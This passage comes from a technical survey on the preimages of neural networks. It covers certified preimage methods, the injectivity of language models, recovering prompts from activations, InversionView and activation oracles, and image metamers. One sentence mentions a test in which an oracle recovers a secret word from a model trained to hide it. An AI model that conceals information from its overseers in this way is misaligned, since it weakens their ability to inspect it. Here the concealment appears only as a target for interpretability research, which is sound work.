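The coverage figures are also less certain than the polytopes. Relaxation proves that each polytope lies inside the preimage, but both volumes in the coverage ratio are estimated from random samples. With 2,000 samples per part, the confidence intervals in the image tests were usually less than one percentage point wide.

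A fairness test shows that the error can be larger. The network had three inputs and two hidden units and predicted whether a person had a high income. PREMAP2 split on both units, which made its polytopes exact, and estimated that the network predicted a high income for 58.4 per cent of women. ProbSpec, a competing method, gave a range of 56.4 to 57.4 per cent. The samples were uniform but the assumed population was not, so most samples had little weight in the estimate.

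For a larger network with ten and five hidden units, Björklund and colleagues conclude that the gap between men and women always exceeds the limit of 15 percentage points. But their average lower bound for men, 66.9 per cent, is only 13.7 points above their average upper bound for women, 53.2 per cent, so these averages don't establish the violation.

### Accepting a small error

RF-ProVe, a method by Marzari and colleagues, returns boxes of inputs without proving that every input in them has the property. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them, then trains many small decision trees on the labels. Each tree divides the input region into axis-aligned boxes, and RF-ProVe collects the boxes that contain only samples with the property. A box could pass this test by chance, so RF-ProVe draws n new samples from it and discards it if any of them lacks the property.

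The rule for n is short to derive. If less than a fraction R of the box has the property, all n samples have it with a probability below Rⁿ. Making Rⁿ at most δ requires

n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

Marzari and colleagues choose R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which gives 1,379 samples per box. With these values, a box that is less than 99.5 per cent correct has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. The number of samples required doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network.

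On the lunar lander, removing this check raised the error from 0.3 to 3.5 per cent and the number of boxes from 42 to 190.

The table compares RF-ProVe on two tasks with earlier methods, including ε-ProVe, a statistical method that uses a single decision tree. The target was 90 per cent coverage.

| Method | VCAS pieces | VCAS time | Dubins rejoin pieces | Dubins rejoin coverage | Dubins rejoin time |
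|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131 | 6,352 s | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| PREMAP | 15 | 12.8 s | 1,002 | 78.7% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 122 | 0.65 s | 4,929 | 85.0% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 15 | 0.3 s | 136 | 90.1% | 66 s |

The Dubins rejoin figures aren't comparable with those for PREMAP2, because the input ranges and splitting methods differ. RF-ProVe isn't always the fastest. On the lunar lander, it took 59 seconds and ε-ProVe took 12, although ε-ProVe returned ten times as many boxes.

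The statistical guarantee is weaker than it looks in two ways. It applies to each box separately, so if RF-ProVe tests 1,000 bad boxes, it may accept one of them on average. Dividing δ by 1,000 would fix this and only double the number of samples per box. RF-ProVe also accepts a box without drawing new samples if the box already contains enough training samples. Those samples helped to select the box, so they aren't an independent test of it.

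Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on coverage, but the proof assumes that the preimage is a union of axis-aligned boxes. The bound also requires far more training data than they used. For trees of depth 5, it requires more than 1,379 × 32² samples, or about 1.4 million, even for a network with two inputs. Their coverage figures therefore come from a separate estimate on fresh samples, as PREMAP's do.

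An error of 0.3 per cent is unacceptable in a proof that a controller never fails, because the failures might be in that 0.3 per cent. It matters less to Clement and colleagues, who use the same kind of enumeration to find mistakes for further training. They test each sampled state exactly before training on it, so a box that contains some correct states wastes only a little time. Missing a region would be worse, since the mistakes there would go uncorrected. The final network still has to pass formal verification.

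### A predictor with exact sublevel sets

All of the methods above start from a network that someone has already trained. In September 2026, Hess and Feuerriegel proposed training a different kind of predictor, TRIO, whose sublevel sets are easy to write down. It has the form

F(x) = min over r = 1, …, Q of [β_r + φ_r(d_r(x))],

where

d_r(x) = √((x − c_r)ᵀA_r(x − c_r)).

Each of the Q terms has a centre c_r, and d_r is constant on ellipsoids around it. The matrix A_r sets the shape of these ellipsoids and is positive definite, so d_r is zero only at the centre. The function φ_r starts at 0 and increases strictly and without limit. It can be a simple power or a neural network whose output can only increase with its input. Training fits all of these parts to the data together.

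Their theorem states that for any target g,

{x : F(x) ≤ g} = the union of the ellipsoids d_r(x) ≤ φ_r⁻¹(g − β_r), over all r with β_r ≤ g.

The minimum is at most g exactly when at least one term is at most g, so the sublevel set is the union of the terms' sublevel sets. A term with β_r above g can't be at most g, because φ_r is never negative. For every other term, β_r + φ_r(d_r) ≤ g holds exactly when d_r ≤ φ_r⁻¹(g − β_r), because φ_r is strictly increasing. So φ_r affects the sublevel set only through this one number.

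For example, suppose that two terms in the plane use φ(d) = d² and ordinary distance. The first has centre (0, 0) and β = 0, and the second has centre (3, 0) and β = 1. For g = 0.5, the sublevel set is a single disc with radius 0.71. For g = 2, it is two separate discs with radii 1.41 and 1. The discs touch at g = 2.78, and for higher values the set has one component.

Hess and Feuerriegel also prove that TRIO can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to within any error ε. The sublevel sets then match to within a shift of ε in the target, for all targets at once. For functions whose slope is limited, the guaranteed error falls in proportion to Q^(−1/d), where Q is the number of terms and d is the number of inputs. Halving this error takes four times as many terms with two inputs, 32 times as many with five, and 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many with the 784 pixels of a handwritten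 digit. Real data may need far fewer terms than this guarantee requires.

On a standard test function with two inputs, TRIO produced its sublevel set in 0.01 seconds, while PREMAP2 took 7 seconds to cover 42 per cent of a sublevel set and 228 seconds to cover 80 per cent. But PREMAP2 was run on a different model, an ordinary ReLU network with about as many parameters. The comparison shows what one can gain by choosing a model for its preimages, but it isn't evidence of a faster way to analyse an existing network.

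The exact sublevel sets of a learned predictor needn't match those of the true function. In Hess and Feuerriegel's hardest test with two inputs, the area shared by TRIO's sublevel sets and the true ones was on average 84 per cent of their combined area, even though TRIO described its own sets perfectly. If F is within ε of the true function everywhere, the sublevel set of F at g − ε lies inside the true one at g, and the sublevel set of F at g + ε contains it. A low average error on test data doesn't establish such an ε.

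Another experiment shows the same limit. The task was to feed as much renewable power as possible into a simulated electricity grid at five points without overloading it. TRIO found its model's best solution in 7 milliseconds. Its solutions averaged 109.5 megawatts, and all of them passed a check in the full simulator. Local search on a smooth neural network gave 112.0 megawatts, and its solutions also passed every check, but without proof that they were the best for that model.

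### Whether a certified region is an explanation

A certified region proves where a property holds, which no number of traced curves can do, but it may not give a description that a person can use. An upright box in n dimensions takes 2n numbers to write down, so with eight inputs, a list of 4,929 boxes would contain nearly 79,000 numbers. Even RF-ProVe's 136 boxes would take more than 2,000. A reader could look up a given input in such a list but would have trouble saying what the inputs in the boxes have in common.

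The number of pieces in a certificate depends partly on the shapes the method can use, so more pieces don't always mean a more complicated preimage. One could approximate a disc with thousands of boxes, with no record in the list that the shape was a disc. TRIO would need only one ellipsoid for the disc, but might need many for a triangle.

Reducing a preimage to a single number can make it easier to interpret. Björklund and colleagues moved a 4 × 4 patch across an image and estimated, for each position, what share of all possible patches left the classification unchanged. They tested this on 20 images, each made of one traffic sign and three unrelated pictures. Every position the measure marked as important was on the sign. But the measure uses the preimage's sampled volume rather than the certified polytopes, so one could compute it by running the network on random patches. In about a fifth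 of cases, the estimate showed no patch that could change the classification, so the ranking relied on how long PREMAP2 took.

Certified bounds can be more useful when someone already has a rule to test. For example, someone might guess that the parking network chooses lot 1 whenever both coordinates are at most 0.6. The lower bound for lot 1 against lot 2 is −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98, and its minimum on that square is 0.51, at (0.6, 0). The lower bound against lot 3 is 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63, and its minimum is 0.03, at (0, 0.6). Both minimums are positive, so lot 1 scores higher than lots 2 and 3 throughout the square, and a similar bound for lot 4 would complete the proof. The rule would cover only 36 per cent of lot 1, but it fits in one sentence. A search such as Wetzel's could supply a formula as the starting point for such a rule, and the bounds could then test the rule on every input in a region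 instead of a sample.

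## Reading a transformer's activations through preimages

A language model's inputs are sequences of tokens, so boxes and polytopes can't describe a set of them, but people can read them and look for what they have in common. Some researchers read prompts this way to study activations, the vectors that a transformer computes between its input and its output. They treat an activation as the output of the part of the model before it, so its preimage is the set of prompts that produce it.

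### From shared activations to encoded information

Let f(x) be the activation that a prompt x produces at one site in the model, such as the output of one layer at the last token. The argument for reading it through its preimage has three steps:

1. The later layers receive nothing from this site except the vector f(x).
2. If two prompts give the same vector, nothing that the later layers compute from it can differ between them.
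3. The vector therefore carries no information about properties that vary within its preimage. It encodes what the prompts in the preimage have in common and other prompts lack.

A property of the prompt is computable from f(x) if and only if it is constant on every preimage of f. If it is constant, we can in principle list its value for every vector, whereas a property that varies within a preimage would require two values for the same vector. For example, the first layer of the hexagon network maps a whole side of the hexagon to (1, 0, 0), so nothing after that layer can depend on where along the side the input was.

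The first step covers only one site, and later layers may get a fact missing there from another position or through a skip connection. The argument also concerns what the later layers could compute from the vector, which may be much more than they actually compute.

### Language models are almost surely injective

In a model like GPT-2, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from this vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, no two prompts share it.

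For two different prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the last vector when the model's weights are θ, and let

h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|².

The two prompts collide exactly at the weights where h is zero. If every part of the model is an analytic function of the weights, so is h, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. To show that h is not zero everywhere, we need only one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the last tokens differ, we can switch off everything except the vectors for the token and its position. Otherwise, we can set an attention head to copy the token from the first position where the prompts differ to the last position. Random initial weights therefore avoid a collision between s and s′ with probability 1. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, random initial weights also avoid all collisions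 among them with probability 1.

Training could create a collision only by moving the weights into this set of zero volume. The set's preimage under a gradient step contains all the weights that the step would move into the set, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that this preimage also has zero volume. Their theorem covers any fixed number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

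The theorem assumes exact real numbers and analytic activation functions such as GELU or tanh, so it doesn't cover ReLU. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) points out that gradient clipping and low-precision training also fall outside such proofs. Rounding can force collisions. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ full-length prompts. A vector of 768 numbers with 16 bits each has only about 10³⁶⁹⁹ possible values, so many of those prompts would have to share one. With 32 bits there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ values, enough for every prompt to have its own.

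The theorem also applies only to prompts, not to arbitrary input vectors. Ten tokens enter the smallest GPT-2 as 7,680 numbers, and the last vector has 768, so the preimage of that vector among all possible inputs normally has dimension 6,912. SiMEC and the surjectivity results deal with arbitrary input vectors, but almost surely only one point in this preimage is a real prompt.

### How far apart the vectors are

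Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions by comparing the last vectors of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, about 5 billion pairs in all. The threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001, and they found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, which fits Gemma's vocabulary size, but the same calculation for GPT-2 gives only about 13 billion. Either number is a tiny fraction of all possible pairs, so the tests support the theorem but don't prove anything about untested prompts.

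Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It needs the vectors at every position of one layer, not just the last position. Starting at the first position, it runs the model on candidate tokens until one gives the observed vector, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most TV trials. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT used a gradient-based ranking of the candidates to recover every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds, while trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds. Anyone who stores these vectors is therefore storing the user's text. Recovering a prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for future work.

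Small enough errors can't make distinct activations equal. If the closest two vectors in a finite set are a distance m apart, moving every vector by less than m/2 can't make any two of them equal. Von Strauss proves that m/2 is the limit, because two vectors at distance m could meet halfway. When he rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per number, none of his sampled prompts collided, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible because a model with rounded weights can still produce activations that differ slightly, while rounding the activations themselves can erase those differences.

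### Why exact preimages say too little

If each preimage contains only one prompt, the last vector encodes every property of that prompt, including whether its number of letters is even. Like surjectivity, this holds for random weights too, so it isn't evidence of learning. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe (a small model trained to read some property from an activation) fails, the information isn't missing. That seems right, but it also means that finding information in an activation is weak evidence that the model uses it.

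In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) studied a small model trained to add three-digit numbers. They looked at its activation vector at the plus sign in 982 + 347. The inputs with the most similar activations all had a first number beginning with 98, which suggests that the vector encodes those two digits. But the activations at this site differ by at most 1.84 per cent of the vector's length between any two inputs. When Huang and colleagues replaced the activation with its average over the test set, the model's predictions barely changed.

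Their remedy is to count two activations as the same if they are close enough. Given a query input with activation z, a distance D and a threshold ε, they define the ε-preimage as

{x ∈ X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε},

where X is the set of valid inputs. (For sequences, x belongs to the set if its activation at any position is close enough to z.) This is still a preimage, but of a small region around z instead of a single value. Unlike exact preimages, ε-preimages can overlap without being equal. A second input can be close to the query and a third close to the second, while the third is too far from the query. The second step of the argument therefore no longer holds exactly. Later layers could still distinguish two inputs in the same ε-preimage, but only by amplifying a small difference.

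For their smallest models, Huang and colleagues defined D as the length of the difference between the two vectors divided by the length of z. For GPT-2 they used the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. They set ε to 0.1 in most cases, which is less strict for the cosine distance. A cosine distance of 0.1 allows an angle of about 26°, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by √0.2, or about 45 per cent, of their length. This helps explain why they needed a threshold of about 0.4 to reach the same interpretations when they tried the first distance on GPT-2.

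### Proposing inputs and checking them

There are far too many sentences to test one by one, so InversionView trains a second model, the decoder, to propose members of the ε-preimage:

1. Run the original model on many inputs and record its activations.
2. Train the decoder to produce each input from its activation.
3. Give the decoder the query activation and sample many inputs. Adding noise to the activation, or making the sampling more random, gives more varied results.
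4. Run the original model on each sample and measure its distance from the query activation.

A researcher then compares the samples inside the ε-preimage with those outside it. The decoder doesn't have to be accurate, because the researcher can tell from the distance when a proposed input's activation is too far from the target. SIPIT checks its candidate tokens in the same way.

### Counting letters

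The first test used a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. Given an input like "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it must count how many times the letter after the bar appears before the bar, which is 8 here. Each input has three different letters, each appearing one to nine times. Huang and colleagues generated 1.56 million examples and trained the model on three quarters of them. It was right on 99.53 per cent of the rest.

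In the first layer, the letter after the bar attends to its earlier occurrences. In one example, that letter was g and the input had three g's. After the attention step, every sample in the ε-preimage also had g after the bar, but some had four g's instead of three. The layer then applies its MLP, a small feedforward network that acts on each position separately, and after this step only inputs with three g's remained in the ε-preimage. In another example, with seven a's, the closest sampled input with eight a's was 0.065 away before the MLP and 0.158 away after it.

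In the second layer, the colon attends to the letter after the bar. The samples there still had the right count, but the letter could be c or m instead of g. The answer depends only on the count, and changing the letter now hardly affects the activation. The preimages suggest a simple algorithm in which the first layer counts the chosen letter and the second copies the count to the colon.

Huang and colleagues tested this by activation patching, which means running the model on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another. The two inputs differed by one letter before the bar, which changed the count. Patching the first-layer head's output at that letter accounted for the whole effect on the answer, and then patching the second-layer head's output at the colon added almost nothing. Patching the second-layer output first also accounted for the whole effect. Both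 results are expected if the count passes through the first-layer head and then the second-layer head.

But the algorithm was incomplete. When the second input could differ in any way, including its length, patching also revealed other sources of information. The model uses position as a rough clue to the count, since longer inputs tend to have higher counts. The inputs in the ε-preimages at the colon had roughly the same length as the query, which confirmed this. One-letter changes had not revealed it because they keep the length fixed.

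### Names in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads involved in this task and worked out their functions through patching experiments, each designed for a particular question. Huang and colleagues later trained a decoder on 250,000 sentences of this type and compared its results with those findings.

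For one head that Wang and colleagues had found to copy the right name to the end, every sample in the ε-preimage had the same recipient, Justin, while the rest of the sentence varied. For another head, the names varied but the repeated name always came first, so the head's output encodes the order of the names and not the names themselves. The results agreed with the earlier account for 23 of the 26 heads.

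Two of the other three heads appeared to encode the repeated name. Wang and colleagues had suggested that they encoded the name's position instead, but hadn't tested what information the heads moved. The third head appeared to encode almost nothing. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might detect whether a sentence has this structure at all, which the decoder couldn't show because every sentence in X has the structure. An ε-preimage only reveals information that distinguishes the inputs in X from one another, so a head can appear to encode almost nothing if X is too narrow.

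### Adding three-digit numbers

The addition model has two layers with four heads each, and answered 98.01 per cent of test problems correctly. To write the first digit of the answer, it needs the two hundreds digits and any carry from the tens. At the equals sign, the ε-preimages for three of the first layer's heads preserved one or both of the hundreds digits, and those for the fourth preserved the tens digits, at least approximately. After the model combined this information, the samples had the same hundreds digits and the same carry, or lack of one, from the tens.

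Attention patterns alone can mislead. On one input, a head attended almost entirely to one tens digit, an 8, but the other tens digit was at least 4 in every sample in the ε-preimage. When Huang and colleagues wrote inputs with that other digit below 4, the activation changed a lot because the head attended differently. The head's output therefore contained information about a digit that received almost no attention.

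The preimages also showed that the model had no consistent route for a carry from the ones digits to the first digit of the answer. This matters when the tens digits add up to 9, as in 351 + 249 = 600. Without the carry from 1 + 9, the first digit would be 5.

All of the model's errors were on problems of this kind, which make up a tenth of all problems. The model got 80.06 per cent of these right in the test set, which gives the observed overall accuracy of 98.01 per cent. But if it had no information about the ones digits, it would have to guess and would be right about half the time, so its overall accuracy would be about 95 per cent. Huang and colleagues found faint traces of the ones digits in some activations, which may account for the difference. By ARC's standard, the explanation shows where the errors are but doesn't predict how many there will be.

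Patching supported the proposed routes for every digit of the answer. The largest effect from a component outside these routes was 5.92 per cent of the total.

### Recalling facts

The largest model Huang and colleagues studied was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. It completes statements such as "LGA 775 is created by" with "Intel". They chose 25 attention heads in the upper half of the model that often contribute to the prediction, and built the decoder from a pretrained GPT-2 Medium so that it would already encode many facts. They raised the cosine distance threshold to 0.25, which allows an angle of about 41°, because the decoder often produced too few varied samples at smaller distances.

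Some heads almost always encoded the relation, such as "developed by". Others encoded something about the subject, such as a connection with the Czech Republic, and some encoded either one, depending on the input. The fact about the subject usually wasn't the one the prompt asked for. When the prompt asked who owned a company, for example, one head encoded that the company had to do with audio. This fits an earlier proposal that the model adds up separate contributions from the subject and the relation, and that the right answer is the one both support. With only 25 heads examined, other mechanisms remain possible.

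An odd member of one ε-preimage also revealed a mistake in GPT-2 XL. The query activation seemed to encode a connection with Canada. Its ε-preimage included "York University", which is in Canada, and excluded "University of York", which is in England, but it also included "U of York". Given "U of York is located in", GPT-2 XL ranked Canada and Scarborough among its 12 most likely next tokens, but not England or Yorkshire. Huang and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their patching experiments cover only the counting and addition models.

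### Choosing the threshold

Huang and colleagues argue that different values of the threshold ε give more or less detailed versions of the same finding, in reply to the possible objection that the information comes from the researcher's choice of ε and not from the activation. For one head on the problem 550 + 737, the ε-preimage at a very small threshold contains only problems whose first number has 5 in the hundreds place and whose second has 7. At a larger threshold, it also includes problems with those two digits swapped. At a still larger threshold, the problems have only a 5 in the hundreds place in common.

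The sets are nested, like sublevel sets, so a property that all the inputs share at a large threshold is also shared at every smaller one, and two thresholds can't give contradictory results. But nesting doesn't settle which level of detail the model uses. At the plus sign, a small threshold would have suggested that the model uses two digits that have no effect on the answer. Huang and colleagues set ε where they could read "coherent concepts" from the samples, which risks favouring a tidy explanation over a correct one. Patching can test their choice by swapping activations between inputs in the same ε-preimage and checking whether the output stays the same.

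### Inputs the decoder never proposes

The decoder may also miss part of the ε-preimage. If it proposed only sentences about John when sentences about Mary were just as close, the activation would seem to encode the name when it doesn't. A single sample without a property refutes the claim that the activation encodes it, but samples can't prove the claim, however many of them have the property.

For addition, Huang and colleagues could check this directly. They chose eight activations at random and calculated the decoder's probability of producing each of the 810,000 possible problems. No problem close to the query had an unusually low probability. Problems near the edge of the ε-preimage sometimes did, but noise and more random sampling reduced the gap. For other tasks, they recommend writing inputs that lack the supposed property and measuring their distances. In their experiments, all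 such inputs fell outside the ε-preimage.

Both checks are weaker for large models. Nobody can list all the sentences that GPT-2 XL accepts, and a researcher can only write counterexamples to a hypothesis they already have. When the decoder finds few samples close to a GPT-2 XL activation, Huang and colleagues can't tell whether few exist or the decoder needs more training.

### Distances that the later layers don't use

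The choice of distance seems to me the most serious problem, and the letter-counting model shows why.

Before the MLP, the activations for an input with eight a's and one with seven are only 0.065 apart, so both inputs are in the same ε-preimage at the threshold of 0.1. After the MLP, their activations are far apart. Since the MLP receives only the earlier activation, that activation must already have encoded the exact count in a form the MLP could use, even though a literal reading of the preimage implies that it doesn't encode the difference.

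Conversely, a large difference between two activations has no effect on a later head if it lies along a null direction of the weight matrix that the head applies to its input. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that treating every dimension equally may not be ideal. One alternative would be to measure how far the later layers' output moves, as the pullback metric does for small steps. The threshold would then correspond to a change in the model's behaviour, though the result would depend on which later output one chose.

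### Decoding activations into text

Later methods use larger language models as decoders and usually describe an activation instead of finding inputs that produce it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The method inserts the activations at placeholder tokens in the prompt and follows them with a question in ordinary language. Training tasks include predicting the tokens before or after an activation and answering questions about the original model's instructions. The tests include recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it.

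An oracle can answer questions about abstract properties that are hard to spot in a list of samples. But its answer isn't an input, so one can't run the original model on it and measure a distance. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation represents and what an oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't show that the concept is absent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is correct.

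Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which check a description of an activation by rebuilding the activation from it. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), one model writes the description and a second rebuilds the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, and found the descriptions informative. But the descriptions also contained false claims about the text the model had read, and further training didn't make these less frequent. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the approach to differences between activations.

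| Method | What it returns | How it checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | The exact prompt | Runs the original model on each candidate token |
| InversionView | Many inputs with similar activations | Runs the original model on each input |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | No check on individual answers |
| Natural language autoencoder | A description | A second trained model rebuilds the activation |

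The autoencoder's check is weaker than InversionView's because the second model learns together with the first. A close reconstruction shows that the second model can recover the activation from the description, but not that the original model would produce that activation for a text that fits the description.

False details also mean different things in the two methods. When InversionView replaces g with c and the activation stays close, the wrong letter shows that the activation hardly depends on the letter. A false detail in a description might mean the same, or the model that wrote the description might have made it up. One can check by writing several texts that differ only in that detail, running the original model on them and comparing the activations.

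## What image networks fail to distinguish

An image classifier can't give every image its own list of logits, whereas a language model almost surely gives every prompt its own activation. ImageNet is a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Classifiers for it usually take 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and return 1,000 logits. For a smooth network, the set of inputs that produce the same 1,000 logits normally has dimension 150,528 − 1,000 = 149,528.

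Different images still share outputs when colour values and logits are rounded. With 8 bits per colour value there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images, but 1,000 logits of 32 bits each can form at most 10⁹⁶³³ different lists. On average, more than 10³⁵²⁰⁰⁰ images therefore share each list, whatever the network's weights are.

Nobody can map a set of this size, because taking just two points along each dimension would give about 10⁴⁵⁰¹² images. Researchers instead sample the set or follow paths in it. Benfenati and Marta estimate that a random walk on the 774-dimensional preimage of a digit classifier has about a 0.06 per cent chance of visiting the same image twice. The chance is roughly 1 in 2d for d dimensions, so it would be about 1 in 300,000 for an ImageNet preimage. Almost every step therefore gives a new image, but any feasible walk covers only a tiny fraction of the set.

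Even a perfect classifier would have enormous preimages, because pose, lighting and background can all change without changing what a picture shows. A large preimage is therefore a fault only if it contains images that show different things to a person.

### Finding one image for a chosen output

Inversion by optimisation became well known through a 2015 paper by Mahendran and Vedaldi. It looks for an image x that minimises

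|f(x) − y|² + λR(x),

where y is the target activation, R penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. R might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, for example, which favours smooth images. Gradient descent changes the image and leaves the weights alone. R has a large influence on which point of the preimage the search finds, so a recognisable result may owe as much to R as to the network.

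Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) used no such penalty in *Inverting Neural Networks*. One of their two methods starts from a random image and runs up to 30 rounds of a root-finding algorithm that uses the Jacobian. They applied it to two vision transformers, ViT-tiny and DINOv3-Base, which read an image as a sequence of patches. After further training on MNIST digits, the models reached accuracies of 95.7 and 99.8 per cent respectively.

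The other method works backwards through fully connected networks with invertible activation functions. It undoes the softmax, then each activation function and each linear layer in turn. When many inputs to a linear layer would give the same output, the method takes the shortest one and adds a random vector that the layer maps to zero.

Every image shown received a probability of at least 0.9 for the chosen digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others. The images for a one-layer network somewhat resembled digits, while those for deeper networks and for both transformers looked random. DINOv3 dates from 2025, so these results are some evidence about recent models, though only on handwritten digits.

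Pattichis and colleagues conclude that the images become more random as networks become more complex. Their method may explain part of this, because the shortest input for a one-layer network is a combination of the ten rows of weights, which tend to resemble blurred digits, while for a deeper network the method introduces new random vectors at every layer. The backward method also misses some images with the chosen probabilities, although they write that it can generate all of them. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but their inverse of softmax returns only logits that average zero.

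### Different pictures with identical logits

An invertible network makes the search unnecessary. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built classifiers F with as many outputs as inputs, where each list of outputs comes from exactly one input. A fixed group of the outputs, s, serves as the logits. The classifier doesn't use the others, n, which Jacobsen et al. call nuisance variables. The preimage of the logits s is then

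{F⁻¹(s, n) : n is any list of nuisance values}.

They combined s from one image with n from another and ran the network backwards. On ImageNet, the result looked like the image that supplied n, but all 1,000 probabilities were exactly those of the image that supplied s. The network's first choice was wrong for 29.5 per cent of test images, compared with 28.7 per cent for VGG19 and 24.7 per cent for ResNet-50, two standard convolutional networks, so its failure to distinguish the pictures was not a sign of an unusually bad classifier. A gradient search gave similar results on ResNet-152, which isn't invertible, though the logits matched only approximately.

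The number of dimensions alone doesn't explain this, because the nuisance variables n could have encoded only pose, lighting and other details irrelevant to the class. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on n alone, and it did even better than the original one. So n contained information about the class, but the logits didn't depend on all of it.

They attribute this to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which falls as the logits predict the label better. Once a few features predict it well, using others lowers the loss very little. To fix this, they add a classifier trained to predict the label from n, and train the main network to make that classifier fail. A further loss term encourages s and n to be independent. On MNIST, changing n in the resulting network altered the style of a digit but not which digit it was.

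They also tested what happens when the few features a network relies on no longer indicate the digit. In one version of MNIST, they added to each training image a single pixel whose position gave away the digit. In another, each digit had its own kind of background texture. The test images had no extra pixel in the first version and randomly assigned textures in the second. All the networks misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of images that still had the clue.

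| Network | Training | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Standard | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible | Standard | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible | With the added terms | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The largest improvements that Jacobsen and colleagues report come from comparing the last row with the first, so they include the effect of a different architecture. With the same architecture, the new loss lowers the error by 22 and 14 percentage points. The gain is substantial, but the network still misclassifies most digits on random textures.

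### Stimuli that only the model recognises

*MAME* presents a way to explore metamers with human feedback. It defines metamers as physically different stimuli that a system, either a person or a model, processes as equivalent. The classic example is two lights with different spectra that look the same colour. The preimage of an activation is a set of metamers for the part of the network that computes it.

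Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) compared models with people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a model's activations for a natural image at one stage, then changed white noise by gradient descent until it produced matching activations at that stage. They kept the result, called a metamer, only if the model gave it the same class as the original image and the two images' activations matched far better than those of random pairs of training images. People then chose one of 16 categories for each metamer and natural image.

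Feather et al. tested whether people would put a metamer in the same category as the original. They didn't require the two to look identical, because a person can notice details irrelevant to the task. If a model shared all the invariances that people use for recognition, people should recognise all of its metamers.

Two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants, tested ten models. When the models were chosen, four of the first five ranked among the top 11 on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. Participants' recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage in every model and was close to chance (1 in 16) at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Participants' wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Two speech models gave similar results in a test with 793 possible words.

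The noisy appearance comes partly from the starting point. The last stage of ResNet-50 before the logits has 2,048 activations. If the network were linear, matching all of them would require changing the noise in at most 2,048 of its 150,528 dimensions, so more than 98 per cent of the dimensions would still contain the original noise. A different starting point would produce a different-looking metamer. The comparison is still valid, because the remaining noise prevents people from recognising the image without affecting the model's activations.

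Feather and colleagues then looked for changes that would make the metamers recognisable:

| Change | Effect on recognition |
|---|---|
| Training without labels (self-supervised learning) | Still close to chance at the last stages |
| Training on images with altered textures, so that shape matters more | No improvement |
| A smoothness penalty when generating the metamers | Some improvement |
| Adversarial training | A larger improvement, but late metamers still less recognisable than natural images |

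Adversarial training means adding small changes to the training images, chosen to make the network misclassify them, and teaching the network to give the original labels anyway. Random changes of the same size didn't help. The smoothness penalty affects which metamer the search finds but leaves the model unchanged, so the improvement it brings isn't evidence that the model has become more like human vision.

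Resistance to adversarial attacks didn't explain the improvement either. Across 26 visual models, more robust models had more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.73), but most of that correlation came from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 models with adversarial training, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of the network AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised one version's metamers much better than the other's.

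How well other models recognised a metamer was a good predictor of how well people did. This suggests that many of the invariances are specific to individual models, because other models trained on the same recognition task should share any invariances the task requires.

### Paths from one photograph to another

Matching activations gives isolated points of a preimage. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for connected paths instead. They fixed only the probability of one class, so the level set normally has 150,527 dimensions. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, moves from a source photograph towards a target photograph of another class:

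1. Subtract the current image from the target.
2. Remove the part of this difference that lies along the gradient, which leaves a null direction for the source class's probability.
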